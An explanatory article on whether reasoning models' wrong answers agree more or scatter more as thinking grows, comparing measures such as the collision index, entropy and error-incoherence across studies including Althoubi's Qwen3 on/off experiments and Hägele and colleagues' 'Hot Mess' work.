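# Whether reasoning models' errors concentrate on one answer as thinking budgets grow

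## What does it mean for wrong answers to concentrate?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate text, called "thinking", before its final answer. The training uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever the model did on the attempts that scored well. Reasoning models do better than ordinary language models on mathematics, science and programming, but they still make mistakes. Because their output is partly random, they can get the same question wrong in different ways. If someone asks one question a hundred times and gets forty wrong answers, those answers might be spread over thirty different values, or they might all be the same.

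Researchers seem to disagree about whether extra thinking makes errors more or less consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched thinking on and off in the same models and found that wrong answers agree more when it is on. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that failures become less consistent the longer models reason. The two studies measure different things and vary thinking in different ways, so comparing them requires some definitions.

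### Thinking tokens and thinking budgets

Language models write in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word or a fragment of a long one. Thinking tokens are the ones a reasoning model writes before its answer. OpenAI says its models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem's complexity.

A thinking budget is the limit or effort level that a user sets for this thinking. On older Claude models, the user sets a number of tokens, at least 1,024. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* documentation describes this number as a target, not a strict cap, and the model may stop well short of it. Newer Claude models reject a token budget and take an effort level instead. OpenAI also uses effort levels, from "none" to "max", though some models may not accept every level.

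The thinking a model actually does on a call is its realized thinking, and it can be far from the budget. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave several models short management decisions to make, requested three different ceilings, and logged the average number of thinking tokens per call:

| Model | Ceiling 1,024 | Ceiling 4,096 | Ceiling 8,192 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
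| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (thinking) | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Raising the ceiling eightfold increased Claude's thinking by about 42%. It had essentially no effect on GPT-5.1, because the service that passed on the requests converted all three ceilings to the same effort level. The ceilings were not enforced for DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, and 79% of the DeepSeek calls exceeded the lowest one. The questions needed little thinking, so harder ones might show larger differences between the settings.

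Asking for a budget in the prompt works no better. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 thinking tokens on school mathematics problems when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. A chart of errors against the requested budget can therefore compare conditions in which the model did nearly the same amount of thinking.

### Why repeated samples differ

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. An unlucky draw early in the chain can lead to a different method or reading of the question, and so to a different answer. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens.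 At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which produces the "greedy" answer.

A model's answer distribution is the probability that it gives each possible final answer to a question. Computing this distribution exactly is impractical because an astronomical number of different reasoning chains can lead to any one answer, so researchers estimate it by sampling the same question repeatedly. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem, while Hägele and colleagues generally drew at least thirty.

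The sampling method affects how concentrated the answers appear. Althoubi used a temperature of 0.6 and Kraishan used 1.0, and a lower temperature usually makes samples more alike, whatever the model. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, Hägele and colleagues also changed the worked examples in the prompt from sample to sample, so the spread they measured includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as randomness in token sampling. These differences make absolute figures hard to compare across papers, so comparisons within one paper are safer.

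### Equal accuracy, different errors

Accuracy is the probability that the distribution puts on the correct answer. It leaves open where the rest of the probability goes.

Two of Althoubi's models had similar accuracy but differed in how often their wrong answers matched. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B with thinking on was right in 95.9% of samples and Olmo-3-Think-32B in 96.2%. Two wrong answers to the same problem matched with probability 0.49 for Qwen and 0.71 for Olmo. Qwen made two or more errors on only 26 of the 500 problems, so the comparison is more useful as an illustration than as a ranking of the two models.

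A more accurate model can also repeat its wrong answers more consistently. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three models on financial questions, then drew eight new samples for every question a model had got wrong and for a random subset of those it had got right. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate, at 69.9%, but also the most often unanimously wrong, on 19% of answers. Llama-3.1-8B was right 60.1% of the time and unanimously wrong on 5% of answers. Roughly two thirds of Qwen's errors were therefore unanimous, compared with about one eighth of Llama's.

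### The collision index

Error concentration is the degree to which a model's wrong answers to one question fall on the same answer. Althoubi measures it with the collision index, the probability that two independently drawn wrong answers to the same question are identical. If a question has $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ give the particular wrong answer $a$, then

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

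The formula counts pairs of wrong samples. There are $n(n-1)$ ways to pick one wrong sample and then another, and in $n_a(n_a-1)$ of them both samples give answer $a$.

Suppose two of eight samples are correct and six are wrong. Four of the wrong samples give the same answer, and the other two differ from it and from each other. C is the fraction of ordered pairs of wrong samples that match, so the correct samples don't affect it. There are 6 × 5 = 30 such pairs, and 4 × 3 = 12 of them match, so C = 12/30 = 0.4. C would be 1 if all six wrong samples gave the same answer and 0 if they all differed.

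Subtracting one matters in small samples. Squaring each answer's share and adding up the squares would be simpler, but it would also pair each sample with itself, so six different answers would score 1/6 instead of 0. With the subtraction, the index is on average the same whether one draws eight samples or eighty.

A stricter notion is the self-consistent error, a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) required the greedy answer to be wrong and all fifteen random samples to match it in meaning. None of the eight-sample cases above would qualify, even the one with C = 1, because two of the samples were correct. The test also gets harder to pass with more samples. A model that gives one wrong answer with probability 0.95 on each draw will repeat it in all eight samples 66% of the time, but in all fifteen only 46% of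 the time, so rates of unanimous error from studies with different sample counts are not directly comparable.

Concentration matters most directly for majority voting, also known as self-consistency, which samples several answers to a question and returns the most frequent one, even if it has less than half the votes. In the 4/1/1 example, majority voting returns the wrong answer by four votes to two. If the six errors had all differed, the correct answer would have won with two votes.

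### Entropy, with and without the correct answers

The other common measure of spread is entropy. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, group a model's incorrect answers by meaning and compute

$$H_{\text{wrong}} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the wrong answers in group $k$. It is zero when every wrong answer is the same and grows as they spread out, so it runs in the opposite direction to the collision index. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Here are both measures for several ways of splitting the six errors, alongside the entropy of all eight answers:

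| Split of the six wrong answers | Collision index | Entropy of wrong answers | Entropy of all eight answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the same | 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 4/1/1 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 3/3 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 2/2/2 | 0.2 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| All different | 0 | 2.58 | 2.75 |

Althoubi's claim that the collision index and error entropy put distributions in the same order is nearly true, but there are exceptions. With six errors, 4/1/1 and 3/3 splits have the same collision index but different entropies. With ten errors, the two measures can contradict each other: a 7/1/1/1 split is more concentrated than 5/5 by the collision index (0.47 against 0.44) but less concentrated by entropy (1.36 bits against 1, where higher means less concentrated). This happens because the collision index gives more weight to the most common wrong answer, while entropy gives more to the rare ones.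 The choice between them will rarely matter for large shifts in the errors.

The last column of the table is a different quantity altogether. If $q$ is the share of correct samples, and all correct samples count as one answer, then

$$H_{\text{all}} = h(q) + (1-q)\,H_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $h(q)$ is the entropy of the plain split between right and wrong. For the 4/1/1 case this gives 0.81 + 0.75 × 1.25 = 1.75 bits. Entropy over all answers thus mixes accuracy with the shape of the errors, and can move when only the accuracy has changed.

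The entropy of all answers can also rise when errors become more concentrated. Suppose a model gets a question wrong in all eight samples, giving one answer seven times and another once. The collision index is 0.75 and the entropy of all answers is 0.54 bits. Suppose the model then improves, so that four samples are right and the other four share the same wrong answer. The collision index rises to 1, its maximum, but the entropy of all answers also rises, to 1 bit. Reporting only the entropy would make the model look less consistent, which is true of its answers as a whole but not of its errors.

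Overall entropy is zero whether a model gives the correct answer eight times or repeats one mistake eight times. The clinical study *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) uses one minus a normalized entropy over all answers as its confidence score, so a model that always picks the same wrong option gets the highest possible score. Li and colleagues note that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a firm false belief from confusion, so they combine it with error entropy to sort failures into four states. Hägele and colleagues' error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that comes from variation between samples, also depends on the correct samples.

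### Ways to get the measurement wrong

The collision index compares pairs of errors, so it can be calculated only for questions with at least two. With exactly two errors, it can only be 0 or 1, which makes the result for a single question noisy. Althoubi averages the index over all qualifying questions. A very accurate model has too few errors on most of a benchmark for those questions to count, so its average covers only the questions that are hardest for it. Two models with different accuracies are then scored on different questions unless the researcher includes only questions that qualify for both.

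Multiple-choice questions raise the collision index expected by chance. A four-option question has three wrong options, and if a model's errors fall on them evenly and at random, two wrong answers will match one time in three (3 × (1/3)² = 1/3). This is an average over many questions, and a single question can score lower, as the 2/2/2 split in the table does at 0.2. With ten options the chance level is 1/9, and on open-ended mathematics it is close to zero. A collision index of 0.6 is therefore much further above chance on MATH-500 than on GPQA-Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level science.

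Equivalent answers have to count as one answer. If two of the four matching errors in the 4/1/1 example are written "0.5" and the other two "1/2", comparing the raw text gives a 2/2/1/1 split and C = 0.13 instead of 0.4. For numbers and option letters, it is enough to clean up the answers and then match them exactly, as Althoubi does. Free-text answers have to be compared by meaning. Tan and colleagues treat two replies as the same answer if a language-inference model classifies each as implying the other. A rule that merges too many answers will make errors look more concentrated than they are.

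Some replies contain no usable answer. One of Althoubi's models appeared to give 20 distinct answers on a four-option benchmark, but only four remained once the unusable replies were removed. Gemma-3-12B, for example, gave a computed value instead of an option letter in 7% of its GPQA-Diamond replies. Other replies are cut off at the token limit. OpenAI warns that this can happen before a model has written anything visible, and long thinking makes it more likely. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B hit Althoubi's limit of 32,768 tokens in 9.2% of samples with thinking on and 6.8% with it off. On MATH-500, which is easier, both rates were under 1%.

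How a researcher treats these cases can change C more than the effect under study does. Suppose the two stragglers in the 4/1/1 example were replies that the limit had cut off. Counting them as two different wrong answers gives C = 0.4, counting them as one shared answer, "none", gives 0.47, and setting them aside leaves four identical errors and C = 1. Setting them aside is the right choice for studying which answers a model's errors settle on, provided the researcher reports how many replies were excluded. Replies of "I don't know" are harder to handle. Li and colleagues leave them out of the error entropy when a model never gets the question right, and include them as an extra category when it sometimes does.

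### Four things called "more thinking"

**Switching thinking on** allows a comparison between a model that writes a thinking chain and one that does not. The cleanest version uses a single set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because comparing a reasoning model with a different ordinary model also changes the training. Althoubi could do this because the Qwen3 models he tested offer both modes from identical weights. Qwen3-8B still wrote more than a bare answer with thinking off, using about 1,200 tokens per MATH-500 problem, compared with about 5,250 with thinking on.

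The option to turn reasoning off is disappearing from the leading commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models reject requests to turn it off, and so does Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic. In other models, the option may have no effect. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,188 thinking tokens in Kraishan's study when the requested budget was zero.

**A larger setting** means that the user raises the token budget or the effort level and changes nothing else. This is the change a customer can make, but the amount of thinking may hardly change in response, as the table of ceilings shows. Effort levels control thinking even more loosely, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* page notes that no level guarantees any thinking on a given request. The companies do not publish how their budgets work, so a higher setting might change how a model thinks as well as how long.

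**Naturally longer runs** are samples that come out longer than others when the question and the setting are both fixed. Hägele and colleagues split each question's samples at the median length and compare the longer half with the shorter. This comparison doesn't control length, so a difference between the halves may not be an effect of length. A chain may have run long because the model was already having difficulty. Comparing questions with long chains to questions with short ones gives even weaker evidence, because harder questions tend to produce longer chains.

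In a **forced extension**, the experimenter inserts text that keeps the model reasoning when it would otherwise finish. Althoubi and Hägele et al. both discuss an experiment of this kind by Ghosal et al. (2025) and distinguish it from their own. A larger budget lets a model continue if it has more to work out, whereas a forced extension makes it continue after it was ready to answer, which seldom happens in ordinary use.

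## Does switching thinking on make wrong answers agree more?

The most direct evidence suggests that switching thinking on makes wrong answers agree more, at least in one family of models. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, and in every comparison their wrong answers matched more often with thinking on. On problems that both modes repeatedly got wrong, the collision index typically rose by 0.12, meaning that about 12 more of every 100 pairs of wrong answers were identical. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion from an economics exam, but measured the consistency of all answers, including correct ones.

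### One model in two modes

A model that uses thinking and a different model that doesn't usually also differ in size and training, and either difference could make errors agree more. Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors stay as common or become more common as models grow. A large reasoning model might therefore repeat its mistakes more than a small non-reasoning model even if thinking had no effect.

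Qwen3 avoids this problem because both modes use the same weights and differ only in a flag in the prompt template. Althoubi also kept the question prompt, sampling settings and grader the same. Qwen3 answered each of 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. The problems came from MATH-500, AIME (90 problems), GPQA-Diamond (198), the AMC mathematics competition (83) and MMLU-Pro (300), a ten-option test of knowledge across many subjects.

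The experiment needed publicly downloadable weights. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had tried and failed to evaluate three reasoning models through hosted services on a small budget. Althoubi recounts that in one attempt, the provider accepted the thinking-mode flag but ignored it.

These are the collision indices for the two Qwen3 models:

| Benchmark | 8B, thinking on | 8B, thinking off | 32B, thinking on | 32B, thinking off |
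| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 0.509 | 0.379 | 0.487 | 0.297 |
| AIME | 0.263 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.096 |
| AMC | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.594 | 0.163 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.771 | 0.650 | 0.744 | 0.609 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.748 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.590 |

The index rises in all ten comparisons, by between 0.035 and 0.431, with a median of 0.133. If switching thinking on had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of ten rises out of ten would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because both models come from the same family and answered the same problems, so that figure overstates the evidence. Althoubi acknowledges this and prefers to say that the index rose on all five benchmarks for each of two sets of weights.

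The index can rise without errors concentrating on one answer. On AIME, thinking roughly doubles it for both models, but with thinking on, about three in four pairs of wrong answers still differ for the 8B model and about four in five for the 32B model. The type of question often matters more than whether thinking is on. Even with thinking off, errors on the two multiple-choice tests agree more than errors on MATH-500 or AIME do with thinking on, partly because the multiple-choice tests offer so few wrong options.

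Althoubi also counted the distinct answers each mode gave across each benchmark. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gave 339 with thinking on and 522 with it off, while Qwen3-32B gave 334 with thinking on and 542 with it off. On the three mathematics sets, the count with thinking on was 43% to 65% of the count with it off.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because they include correct answers and tend to fall when a model makes fewer mistakes. The accuracy and answer rates imply that Qwen3-32B gave about 231 wrong answers on AMC with thinking off and about 37 with it on. It gave 52 distinct answers with thinking on, so at least 15 of them must have been correct. With a sixth as many errors, the number of distinct answers would have dropped even if the errors had been just as scattered. The collision index is better here because it doesn't depend on the number of errors in this way.

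On the multiple-choice tests, both modes used every available option, so the counts are identical and only the distribution over the options changed. Some of the agreement could come from a preference for certain letters. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that GPT-4.1 chose option D on GPQA only about 15% of the time, whether or not the options had been shuffled. Althoubi argues that such a preference can't explain the rise, because it is a property of the weights and the prompt, which both modes share. But thinking might strengthen or weaken the preference's influence on the final answer. Shuffling the options in both modes would test that. The index also rises on the mathematics sets, which have no option letters.

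### Allowing for the harder problems

Thinking makes the models much more accurate, which complicates the comparison because the collision index needs at least two wrong answers to a problem. On AIME, Qwen3-8B was right in 72% of samples with thinking on and 19% with it off, so its average collision index covers 28 problems with thinking on and 79 with it off. On MATH-500, the average covers 25 problems with thinking on and 117 with it off.

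This difference could raise the average even if the errors on each problem were as concentrated as before. Suppose a model gets ten problems wrong with thinking off. On eight of them its errors scatter, with a collision index of 0.2. The other two each contain a trap, which gives an index of 0.8. The average is 0.32. If the model solves six of those eight with thinking on, and its errors on the remaining four problems don't change, the average over those four is 0.5.

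Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. This left nine comparisons. Only seven AMC problems qualified at 32B, fewer than the minimum of ten set in advance, so the largest rise in the table above dropped out. The other nine were all still positive, with a median of 0.124. The table gives each rise with its 95% interval and the number of shared problems:

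| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | +0.084 (−0.075 to 0.238), 21 problems | +0.156 (−0.021 to 0.311), 19 problems |
| AIME | +0.134 (−0.011 to 0.285), 28 problems | +0.095 (−0.023 to 0.221), 28 problems |
| AMC | +0.135 (−0.026 to 0.308), 12 problems | too few problems |
| GPQA-Diamond | +0.129 (0.059 to 0.199), 94 problems | +0.097 (0.020 to 0.173), 77 problems |
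| MMLU-Pro | +0.124 (0.039 to 0.207), 60 problems | +0.088 (−0.018 to 0.193), 47 problems |

The choice of problems accounted for some of the original differences. On MMLU-Pro at 32B, comparing only the shared problems roughly halves the rise, from 0.181 to 0.088. Nearly all of that drop occurs because the thinking-off index is higher on the shared problems (0.678) than on the full set of problems with enough errors (0.590). But on MATH-500 at 8B, the thinking-off index hardly changes.

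The shared problems make up nearly all the problems the models still get wrong with thinking on (94 of 100 for Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond, and all 28 on AIME). So the result applies to questions that remain difficult even with thinking, because the problems that thinking solves have too few wrong answers left to compare.

### Weak points in the evidence

Most of the individual comparisons are too noisy to establish a rise. Six of the ten original intervals exclude zero, but only three of the nine matched ones do (four according to the paper's caption), and all three are on multiple-choice tests. For open-ended mathematics, all five matched comparisons go in the same direction, each based on 12 to 28 problems. That would happen by chance one time in 32 if the five were independent.

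Missing answers are also a concern on AIME. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B failed in 27.8% of its AIME samples, including 7.8% where it gave no answer, so more than a quarter of its failures contain no answer. With thinking off, about 7% of failures contain no answer. Althoubi argues that missing answers can't produce the rise on AIME because the two modes gave usable answers at rates within two percentage points of each other, but that gap is small only as a share of all samples.

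Althoubi excludes unusable replies on the multiple-choice tests but doesn't state an equivalent rule for mathematics, so the AIME index with thinking on could be too high or too low. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem, because the models chose a valid option in more than 99% of samples with thinking on. That and their narrower intervals make them stronger evidence.

All of the controlled evidence comes from Qwen3. Developers use different methods to train models to think, so another model family might respond differently to switching thinking on.

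An on/off comparison also provides only two points, so it doesn't show what happens between them or beyond the longer one. Turning thinking on multiplied token use by 4.2 at 8B and by 4.9 at 32B. The rise might be complete after a few hundred thinking tokens, or errors might scatter again in very long chains. Length may not be the main cause, since the switch also selects a different trained behaviour. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B still wrote about 5,000 tokens per AIME problem, nearly as many as it wrote per MATH-500 problem with thinking on.

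### Comparisons between different models

Althoubi ran four more models to see whether the pattern extends beyond Qwen3. Two are reasoning models from the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo family, and two are ordinary models from Google's Gemma family. Their collision indices were:

| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | 0.480 | 0.662 | 0.624 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | 0.707 | 0.718 | 0.730 |
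| Gemma-3-12B | 0.408 | 0.620 | 0.631 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.441 | 0.722 | 0.640 |

Counting each Qwen3 mode as a separate model gives four reasoning and four non-reasoning models, which make sixteen pairs with one of each. The reasoning model has the higher index in all sixteen pairs on MATH-500, and in fourteen on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Althoubi had correctly predicted that on MATH-500 every reasoning model would have an index above 0.45 and every non-reasoning model below it.

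This is much weaker evidence than the comparison within Qwen3. Four of the eight "models" are the same two sets of Qwen3 weights used in that comparison. The figures also aren't restricted to shared problems, so the more accurate models are again scored on a harder selection. Without Qwen3, little evidence remains outside mathematics. The Olmo model has the higher index in all four Olmo–Gemma pairings on MATH-500, but in only two of the four on each multiple-choice test. Althoubi predicted that Olmo-3-Think-7B would exceed Gemma-3-27B on all three benchmarks, but it did so only on MATH-500.

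Shen and Yao (2026) provide some independent support in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*. They drew twenty samples per question on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond and, for questions where the majority vote was wrong, measured the share of wrong samples that gave the most common wrong answer. If six wrong samples split 4/1/1, for example, the share is 4/6. This share was higher in reasoning-oriented models, and on many questions it was 1. However, the study compared different models, and larger models also had more concentrated errors. Choosing questions where the vote failed also favours concentrated errors in every model, since scattered errors are less likely to outvote the correct answer.

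### Why an economics exam seemed to show the opposite

Akimitsu gave 38 models 60 graduate microeconomics problems. Each problem had four versions, with or without a "red herring" (a passage that looks relevant but has no bearing on the answer) and with or without a request for an explanation. The red herring added a median of 37 words to problems that had a median of 226. Every model answered each version five times, in separate calls at temperature zero. Another language model graded most of the answers against verified solutions.

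The red herring lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Akimitsu found no clear difference in this loss between models that reason and models that don't, but the effect on consistency did differ. A model scored 1 for giving the same final answer all five times and lost 0.2 for each change of answer. The red herring lowered this score by 0.015 among the 17 models that reason by default. It raised the score by about 0.009 among 16 models that can reason but did not do so in these calls, and by about 0.017 among the five with no reasoning mode. The differences between the three groups were jointly significant (p = 0.003).

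Akimitsu concludes that a model without a reasoning mode settles on one wrong answer, whereas a reasoning model "wavers", but the changes are quite small. A fall of 0.015 means one more changed answer in every thirteen sets of five responses, and the rise for models without a reasoning mode means about one fewer in every twelve sets.

The larger problem is that the score, like entropy over all answers, can change when only the accuracy does. That could produce the whole pattern. If a model is right with probability $q$ and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, two of its answers match with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. This is lowest when the model is right half the time. The reasoning models started well above one half, and the red herring pulled them towards it, so their answers should match less often. The models with no reasoning mode started below one half and moved further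 away, so theirs should match more often. Here is what the formula gives for the average accuracies, next to the changes that Akimitsu measured:

| Type of model | Accuracy without and with the red herring | Measured change in consistency score | Change in matching if all errors were identical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons by default (17) | 0.665, 0.551 | −0.015 | −0.05 |
| Can reason, but did not (16) | 0.549, 0.421 | +0.009 | +0.01 |
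| No reasoning mode (5) | 0.443, 0.304 | +0.017 | +0.07 |

The last column is calculated as if errors were completely concentrated in every model, with and without the red herring, and its values still have the same signs and the same order as the measured changes. It is only an illustration, because it treats every problem as equally hard, whereas accuracy on the clean problems ranged from under 1% to nearly 99%, and it uses the chance of a match instead of the number of changes. But it shows that one group's answers can become less consistent and another's more consistent without any difference in how much their errors agree.

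The temperature setting may have contributed too. Akimitsu explains in an appendix that OpenAI's reasoning models and DeepSeek-R1 don't respond to it, so they sampled with their usual randomness, while the models with no reasoning mode followed the setting. If the red herring made every model less certain, answers would change mainly in the models still sampling at random, because a model that always takes its most likely token can give two answers nearly equal probability and still repeat the same one. The appendix lists only some of the reasoning models as ignoring the setting, so this probably isn't the full explanation.

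The groups also contain different models with different training, and only five have no reasoning mode. Even with a perfect measure of error concentration, the experiment would show how a distracting passage affects different kinds of models, not how switching thinking on changes one model's errors.

### Switching thinking on and scoring all answers

Several other studies did switch thinking on and off in the same models, but they too scored the consistency of all answers, not just wrong ones, and their results conflict. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on reworded versions of the same questions. Thinking improved both accuracy and consistency. In *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025), two models answered each question about medical images three times at a temperature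 of 0.8. Thinking lowered consistency by 8.8% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.84% for Seed1.5-VL. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) found that thinking did not improve consistency over ten runs of geographic questions, and Qwen3-1.7B with thinking on was the second least stable configuration in the study.

Differences in accuracy could also explain this conflict, since thinking can move a model's accuracy towards 50% or away from it. These results therefore don't count for or against Althoubi's finding.

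## Are errors more scattered when a model thinks for longer?

Althoubi's on/off comparison doesn't show what happens as thinking gets longer. Hägele and colleagues studied length in three comparisons, with mixed results. Error-incoherence is higher on questions that take more thinking, and higher in longer attempts at the same question than in shorter ones. But when the user sets a larger thinking budget, error-incoherence falls slightly in all the models except Claude Sonnet 4.

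Error-incoherence also depends on accuracy, so it can rise even as wrong answers agree more with each other. This explains part of the apparent conflict with Althoubi, but probably not all of it.

The idea behind the study came from a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of its co-authors, who proposed that smarter entities behave less coherently, so a very capable AI might fail by being a "hot mess" rather than by pursuing the wrong goal. Part of the evidence was a small survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The later study, which Hägele and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, repeats the survey but relies mainly on repeated sampling of language models.

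### Splitting error into bias and variance

Error-incoherence starts from a standard result in statistics:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how far individual answers are from that average. On a multiple-choice question, one can write each answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Averaging the lists gives the share of samples in which the model chose each option. The Brier version of the error is the squared distance between a model's list and the correct one.

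Suppose the correct answer is A, and a model chooses A half the time and B half the time. The squared distance from the correct answer is 0 when it chooses A and 2 when it chooses B, so the average error is 1. Its average answer puts 0.5 on each option, and the squared distance from there to the correct answer, which is the squared bias, is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The other 0.5 is variance. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the error, so it is 0.5. If the model chose B every time, its error would be 2, all of it bias, and its error-incoherence would be 0.

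For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variance over all the questions and divide by the total error:

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}.$$

Questions with more error get more weight, and questions that the model always gets right get none.

Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much error there is. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted on LessWrong, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence would be at least 0.999, even though it would hardly ever fail. A broken model that gave the same output whatever the input would score 0. Hägele and colleagues explain in a revised blog post that they deliberately separated the type of error from the error rate because they wanted to know what errors look like, not how often they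 occur. That aim is reasonable, but the separation is incomplete because accuracy also affects the ratio.

### How error-incoherence relates to the collision index

The Brier version of Hägele and colleagues' measure can be related to the collision index in a few lines, though they don't do this themselves. For one question on which each sample gives a single answer, let $p$ be the accuracy and $s_a$ the share of wrong answers that are $a$. The probability that two wrong answers match is then $C = \sum_a s_a^2$.

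A correct sample has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 2, so the average error is $2(1-p)$. The average answer falls short of the correct one by $1-p$ on the correct option, and puts $(1-p)s_a$ on each wrong option. Squaring and adding gives

$$\text{Bias}^2 = (1-p)^2 + (1-p)^2\sum_a s_a^2 = (1-p)^2(1+C).$$

Everything that isn't squared bias is variance, so

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = 1 - \frac{\text{Bias}^2}{\text{Error}} = 1 - \frac{(1-p)(1+C)}{2}.$$

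Here are some values:

| Accuracy | All errors the same (C = 1) | C = 0.5 | All errors different (C = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.95 |

Accuracy affects the score more than agreement among errors does. A model that is right nine times in ten and always makes the same mistake scores 0.9, while a model that is never right and never repeats a mistake scores only 0.5. When the average answer is nearly correct, almost any error departs from that average and so counts as variance, even if it is the same error every time.

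Error-incoherence can therefore rise while errors concentrate. Suppose a model's accuracy on a question goes from 0.4 to 0.7 and its collision index goes from 0.4 to 0.6. Its error-incoherence then rises from 1 − 0.6 × 1.4/2 = 0.58 to 1 − 0.3 × 1.6/2 = 0.76. By this measure the model's failures have become much less consistent, although its wrong answers match more often. Althoubi found both higher accuracy and more agreement among errors when he switched thinking on, so the two papers could be describing the same behaviour.

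But if accuracy on a question stays the same, error-incoherence can rise only if C falls, which means the wrong answers have become more scattered. So the comparisons that matter for error concentration are those made at equal accuracy.

The formula doesn't apply directly to the paper's main charts, which use a version of the error built on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This version averages the logarithms of the probabilities, so each sample that gives an option zero probability lowers that option's average sharply. Zero has no logarithm, so Hägele and colleagues first add 10⁻¹² to every probability. For a model that answers with a single letter, their definition implies an error-incoherence close to 1 whenever the correct answer is clearly the most common, however concentrated the errors are. If a wrong answer clearly leads with a share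 $m$ of all samples, the value is about $(1-m)/(1-p)$. The value still depends heavily on accuracy, but with accuracy held fixed, it can again rise only if the leading wrong answer loses samples to other wrong answers.

In the main charts, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini gave the probability that each option was correct instead of choosing a single letter, which let them express uncertainty. In this format, uncertainty that stays the same across samples counts as bias. For example, a model that gives A and B 50% each in every sample has no variance and an error-incoherence of 0, while a model that picks A half the time and B half the time scores 0.5 by the Brier version, though its uncertainty may be the same. Variance can also come from probabilities that shift between samples while the favoured option stays the same. The researchers also ran the ordinary single-answer format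 and found the same general pattern with both formats and every version of the error they used.

### The models and tasks

The experiments date from the summer of 2025. Besides the three commercial models, they cover Qwen3 models of several sizes with thinking turned on. The main multiple-choice tests were GPQA and MMLU. MMLU is a four-option test of general knowledge, and the researchers took 100 questions per subject from it, 5,700 in all.

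Each question had 30 samples, three for each of ten different sets of worked examples. In a check with 100 samples per question, the estimates of bias and variance stabilized at around 30 samples, but only when averaged over the benchmark. Estimates for a single question can still be noticeably inaccurate.

The researchers also tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran every task 30 times, limiting each run to 250 messages and one hour, and checked the code with unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of behaviour). In a third group of questions, they asked models about safety-relevant attitudes, such as whether the models would accept being shut down. For the last experiment, they trained small models themselves.

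### Questions that take more thinking

For the first comparison, Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by average thinking length, divided them into equal groups and calculated error-incoherence for each group. On GPQA, error-incoherence rose with thinking length for every model, but the rate differed between model families. Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at each length, although the larger ones were more accurate. Both bias and variance grew with thinking length, but variance grew faster.

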